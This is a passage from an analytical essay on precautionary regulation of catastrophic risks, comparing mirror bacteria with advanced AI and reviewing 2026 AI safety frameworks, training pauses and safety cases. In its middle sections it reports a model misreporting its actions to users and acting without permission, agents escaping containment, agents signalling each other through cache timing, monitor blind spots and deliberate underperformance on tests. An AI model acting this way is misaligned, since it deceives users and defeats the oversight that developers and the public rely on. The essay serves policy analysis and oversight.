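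Most of the 38 scientists who wrote the warning had been sceptical at first. One of them, George Church, said in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala had been trying to make a mirror cell but gave up after studying the risks.

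*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by hosts of a September 2026 meeting on the subject, says some of these fears "cannot be confirmed without their actual creation". But researchers can test parts of the argument safely. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up, which an immune system must do to recognise them, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version should be able to too.

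Adamala and colleagues concluded that the precautions that had worked for recombinant DNA would not be enough for mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium designed to depend on an artificial nutrient might evolve to live without it, and even the most secure laboratories have accidents. Once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily remove its safeguards. Mirror antibiotics would protect only some people and almost no wildlife.

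They also thought a mirror bacterium would be of little use, because chemists can make valuable mirror molecules without one. This makes stopping much easier to justify. If a safe mirror bacterium were worth 0.1 in the worked example instead of 10, the threshold probability would fall from about 1% to 0.01%. There was also little money at stake. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists two American grants from 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total.

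Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. However, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that at a September 2025 workshop, one speaker said that evidence for judging the threat was lacking and that views varied, and another suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism.

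Governments and international bodies have begun to act anyway. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Banning privately funded work would need further legislation, and no binding global ban exists.

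Scientists also disagree about where research should stop, because the techniques that could lead to a mirror organism are useful for making drugs. One speaker at the workshop suggested drawing the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The UK Government's *Mirror life* recommends regulating individual mirror molecules differently from anything that can copy itself. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that any limit has to be in place before the first mirror organism is created, since containment may be impossible afterwards.

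### How AI compares

| Case | Could theory or nature limit the risk beforehand? | Could people proceed in contained steps? | Was stopping cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes, theory | No | No, it was wartime |
| Recombinant DNA | Not at first | Yes | Fairly, for a few months |
| Colliders | Yes, both | No | No, once they were built |
| Mirror life | No | Only with its molecules | Yes |
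| Advanced AI | No | Only with weaker systems | No |

When stopping meant giving up a lot, physicists had an independent reason to think that the risk was tiny. They understood the forces between nuclei well enough to calculate whether air would burn, and they could look at old stars for evidence. Nobody has a comparable theory of which goals a trained AI system will have.

Evidence from nature is of little help either. The closest equivalent to a cosmic-ray argument would be that we see no sign of machines from other civilisations spreading through the galaxy. Tegmark and Bostrom include hostile robots of this kind among their possible catastrophes, and nobody on a planet the robots had reached would survive to report it. Astronomers might still notice them elsewhere in the galaxy, but perhaps no other civilisation has ever built a superintelligence. In that case N in the formula is zero,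 and the absence of visible machines puts no limit on the risk.

AI is most like recombinant DNA in that developers can study weaker systems under containment and relax the rules if the results are good. But an AI system might be able to tell that it is in an experiment, which Martin and Rowe's bacteria could not. Researchers who cripple an AI system also learn less about what a fully capable one would do, whereas biologists could learn what they wanted to know from a crippled strain. After the incidents of 2026, developers also need better evidence that the containment works.

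Mirror life is the case where the evidence most resembles that for AI risk, since scientists can test parts of the argument but not the final step. The proposed ban on mirror life would prohibit something that almost nobody needs. A ban on more capable AI would give up far larger benefits, and companies and governments that expect to gain from AI have strong reasons to resist it. Someone who thinks those benefits are large can consistently oppose creating mirror bacteria at a 0.1% risk of disaster and accept the same risk from AI.

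In three of the four cases, the people who wanted to do the work also made the first judgment about its safety, and AI developers are in the same position. The biologists who gave up on mirror cells show that such people can decide against their own projects, but they had less to lose than AI developers do. Governments could apply Kent's proposal to AI now by asking experts with no stake in a system to agree on the highest acceptable risk before a developer builds it.

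## Rules that act before confirmation, and when to lift them

Even if experts agreed on the highest acceptable risk, governments would have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. Officials who act early may impose rules that turn out not to work or not to be needed, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected when the harm comes. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma.

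The dilemma is worse when the predicted harm is a catastrophe, because conclusive evidence may not come until the catastrophe happens, so a government that waits for that evidence has in effect decided not to act.

### Rules that produce evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar damage. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Newsom's demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He had other objections, including that the bill singled out models by cost rather than use, and he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe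 before acting. Several members of Congress from California had told him more bluntly in a letter that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

The same will be true of any unprecedented catastrophe until it happens. Casper and colleagues still want policy to follow evidence, but they separate rules on substance, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from rules on process, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a rule on substance, and a compulsory nutrition label is a rule on process. Ignorance about AI's risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, which might be an expensive mistake, but it is a reason to hurry with rules on process, because many of them would reduce that ignorance.

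This argument assumes that good evidence won't arrive by itself. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid recording dangers, because an engineer's email about a possible fault can help the other side in a lawsuit. If governments act only on existing evidence, they reward developers who collect less of it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited this by calling for more research whenever regulation seemed close.

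Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures. Among other things, developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. Courts could compare one developer's documents with its competitors', which would give each company a reason to be at least as careful as the others. By the researchers' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only the one that calls for a government institute to study AI.

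Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise want similar rules. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse, but they also called for registration, testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues find these proposals too vague, and complain that five of the 17 had business interests in AI that the article did not list. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute it. By 2025, prominent defenders of evidence-based policy were asking governments to require public disclosure, encourage tests before release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Since Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, the two sides now disagree mainly about how urgent the other rules are.

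California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice.

Rules on process have costs too. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork negligible compared with the whole range of dangers from AI, but it would be fairer to compare it with the part of the danger that the paperwork would remove. Suppose a law requires the developer in the worked example to run a test that catches half of dangerous systems and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones. If she estimates the risk at 2%, the test is worth nothing to her, because she would refuse to deploy even after a pass. If she estimates it at 0.5%, the test is worth about 1.5. If each test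 costs 1, the law is worthwhile only in the second case.

The results may also reveal little about the final risk if dangerous systems show no early signs. A system that behaved well whenever people were watching would produce good results, and officials might become less cautious because of them. This is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but only a weak reason to oppose it, since disclosure is far less restrictive than a ban and would at least show people the failures that developers already know about.

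### Commitments tied to a capability

People who disagree about whether certain evidence will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. AI companies began publishing such conditional commitments in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve that had done so.

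OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, ties safeguards to two levels of model capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to deploy one until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could open routes to harm that did not exist before, and OpenAI must also apply safeguards while developing such a model, even if it has no plans to release it. An internal committee advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

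The advantage of this approach is that people can measure many capabilities before harm occurs. They don't have to wait for a biological attack to learn whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that her system could escape control, and a 4% chance that it would try if it could. The risk is then 2%. If tests show that the system can't escape, the risk falls to almost nothing, whatever the system's aims, and if they show that it can, the risk rises to 4%.

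After that, she can learn little more from capability tests. Her later models will probably have the ability too, and their motives will determine whether they are dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a risk must meet before the company ties firm commitments to it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A permanent loss of control is about as severe and irremediable as a risk can be, but nobody has a reliable way to measure a system's hidden aims. OpenAI put deliberately underperforming in tests, undermining safeguards and replicating autonomously in a separate group for further research because they did not yet meet all five conditions.

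Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense, because nobody can enforce a commitment that depends on something unobservable. But this requirement excludes the risks that are hardest to confirm before harm occurs. Deliberate underperformance also threatens the remaining commitments, because a model that hid its abilities could stay below the thresholds.

Companies can partly fill this gap by testing how models behave as well as what they can do. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI held it back because of its behaviour, without waiting for it to do serious harm. But the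 tests worked because the faults were visible, and they would not have exposed a model that carefully hid them.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

A conditional commitment also has to specify how sure people must be that a model has the capability. One option is to apply the safeguards unless tests have ruled out the capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it could not rule that out as it had for earlier models. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for such weapons.

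OpenAI has taken a similar approach to cybersecurity. In February 2026 it took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company tightened its controls then, before it confirmed the Critical rating in September.

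The "cannot rule out" standard resembles the catastrophe principle that Manson criticised, but it is less extreme. Developers can meet it, since their tests had ruled these capabilities out for earlier models, and failing it leads to safeguards, which cost much less than a ban. In the worked example, a safeguard that costs 1 and halves the risk is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%, while withholding the system is worthwhile only above about 1%. A developer who can't exclude a probability of 0.5% therefore has a reason to add the safeguard and then deploy.

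The standard works badly for a model's motives, because nobody can yet rule out hidden aims in any highly capable model, so every such model would fail. That might be acceptable for safeguards that impose little burden, which developers would keep permanently, but not for a pause.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened a different part of its policy by dropping its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Tan's model of a race between rivals shows why a company might want this exception. If it stops alone, it may lose the race without removing the danger. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to announce the change and to remain more protective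 than the rival.

These exceptions are a problem because the leading companies are usually close together. Amodei himself says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A promise to pause only with a significant lead may therefore seldom apply, and the decision to pause would depend more on competitors' positions than on the danger shown by the tests.

### How the pauses of 2026 began and ended

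Despite these exceptions, both companies held back some of their work in 2026, as the three cases in the table show. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, and pretraining is the earlier stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of data.

| Company and start | What it held back | How the pause ended or is due to end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and started the large run on 28 August |
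| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI repaired its containment and resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Due in January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also decided to rewrite its safety rules. The September pause began after a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error.

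OpenAI used the September pause to test its containment by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a computer's memory cache. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, barred its most advanced models from the live internet during training, and resumed after 11 days.

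This test was useful because the containment could fail it, and did. The final result is only partly reassuring. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may exist. The test also relied on agents reporting what they found, and an agent that wanted to escape later would have a reason to keep its best route secret. Even perfect containment would not show what the agents would do outside it.

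OpenAI itself decided when to end the pause, and the public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also covers a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The review found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

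Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they build AI, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. On that view, a delay is only as valuable as the work people do during it. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

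Outsiders have little way to check any of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was still under way at the start of December 2026.

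### What could show that it is safe to go ahead?

A precaution needs a condition for lifting it. OpenAI has written that developers should not let AI improve itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, but this doesn't specify what evidence would show that it's safe. If only a disaster could confirm the danger, people can't wait for decisive proof of safety either. They can only gather enough evidence to make the probability of catastrophe low enough that going ahead is worthwhile.

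The simplest exit condition is a fixed date, which is easy to verify and stops a temporary measure from becoming permanent by neglect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, though it allows safety work during that time (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). TechTrenches adds that Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. These waits resemble Bostrom's advice to pause after building a powerful system and before relying on it.

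But the end date arrives whether or not anyone has made the system safer. People who worry about that usually want the power to extend the precaution, and they then have to decide whether it ends or continues by default if nobody can agree. Like the burden of proof, this default determines the outcome when nobody can prove danger or safety before harm occurs, unless people agree to accept something less than proof.

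Safety milestones are one way to decide when to lift precautionary rules. Regulators did something similar when they relaxed the gene-splicing rules after Asilomar. For AI, milestones might include a monitoring system that catches nearly all planted misbehaviour, or a method that predicts how a model's aims will change with further training.

If a dangerous system has a 30% chance of meeting each milestone and a safe one always meets it, each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. If the milestones are independent, these ratios multiply. The table shows how many successes the developer in the worked example would need before deploying.

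| Risk at the start | Milestones needed | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.8% |

People with very different priors could therefore agree on a list of milestones but disagree about how far down it a developer has to go. Someone with Irving's prior of 50% would ask for only four times as many successes as someone with a prior of 2%.

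That result depends heavily on the tests being independent. If a tenth of dangerous systems could recognise and pass every test, the combined likelihood ratio could never fall below 0.1, however many tests the developer added. Someone who initially put the risk at 5% could still be satisfied, but not someone who started above about 9%. For someone who started at 50%, the estimate would never fall below about 9%. People too pessimistic to be satisfied by these tests would need evidence that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation, such as a reliable way to read its aims from its internal workings.

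On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed milestones for the whole industry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

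OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains models make by reasoning in steps. It also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from internal code.

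The proposed test for crossing the first limit, whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, is more promising. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. Researchers can measure how often monitors catch such behaviour, so a developer could fail this test before anything terrible happened. Present models may be getting harder to monitor. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, Pachocki acknowledged in September that this was true of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with its predecessor's. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify the consequences for a company that broke the rules.

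A **safety case** is a structured argument, drawing on different kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considered how AI developers could use them too. "Safe enough" there means the risk is acceptable, so a developer does not have to prove that it is zero.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard. 卜 gives the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documents would cover how OpenAI trains a model to be aligned, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team would write a dissent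 looking for holes in the argument. Each senior leader reviewing the argument, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time, and OpenAI would have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermined the argument.

The dissent addresses the problem Ord and colleagues identified, that an argument that a risk is tiny may itself contain a mistake. The automatic stop is also sensible, because it doesn't require anyone to establish that a catastrophe is coming. But the strength of a safety case depends on whether it relies mainly on containment or on alignment. Developers can test containment by attacking it, as OpenAI did, but they have much less evidence about how a model would behave if containment failed. OpenAI says it relies heavily on containment during training because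 it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Wide deployment gives a model more access and makes safety depend more on alignment, so the case for safety becomes harder to make as the possible harm grows.

The blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's list but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a team listing risks one by one can answer every objection it has thought of and still miss the one that matters.

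**Outside judgement** could at least prevent developers from deciding alone whether their evidence is good enough. Amodei has called for compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR has examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which outsiders could not have measured from press releases.

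Such access is fragile while it depends on the company's consent. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. Mediafax reports that OpenAI accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they had acted within the normal practices of the time, and that their dismissal has made colleagues afraid to work with outside experts. OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns. A law that specified what evaluators may see would leave less room for such disputes.

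Outside evaluators have no test for superintelligence either, but they can check whether a developer has met the agreed milestones and whether its safety case omits unwelcome results. Their technical expertise gives them no special authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable for everyone else.

### When nothing happens

If a precaution works, people see no disaster and may conclude that they never needed it. This is often what people mean by the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term for a different problem, that a measure can help a population a great deal while offering little to each person in it.)

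The repair of computers before the year 2000 is a familiar example. Many programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing them, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, because countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared less and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs answered that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Both sides could explain why there were so few failures, so the outcome did little to settle the argument.

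Engineers had stronger evidence from before the date. They could set the clock forward on a test computer, watch a program fail, repair it and run it again. Their records could show that particular repairs were necessary, even if they could not show that all the money was well spent.

AI developers can keep similar records for some precautions. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in the company's containment. These were real whether or not any agent would have used them, so OpenAI has evidence that the containment needed work. Developers could also publish the escapes they blocked, the tests their models failed and the mistakes that dissenting reviewers found. This could help maintain political support for a precaution, which is likely to fall the longer nothing happens.

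None of these records would show whether a system that people decided not to build would have escaped control. An engineer in 1999 could set a spare machine's clock to 2000 to see what happened, but AI developers have no equivalent way to test what a system would do with a real opportunity to take over. Supporters of a pause would have to defend it with the evidence and probabilities available when they adopted it. Critics could reasonably ask them to write those down at the start, along with what would persuade them to end the pause.
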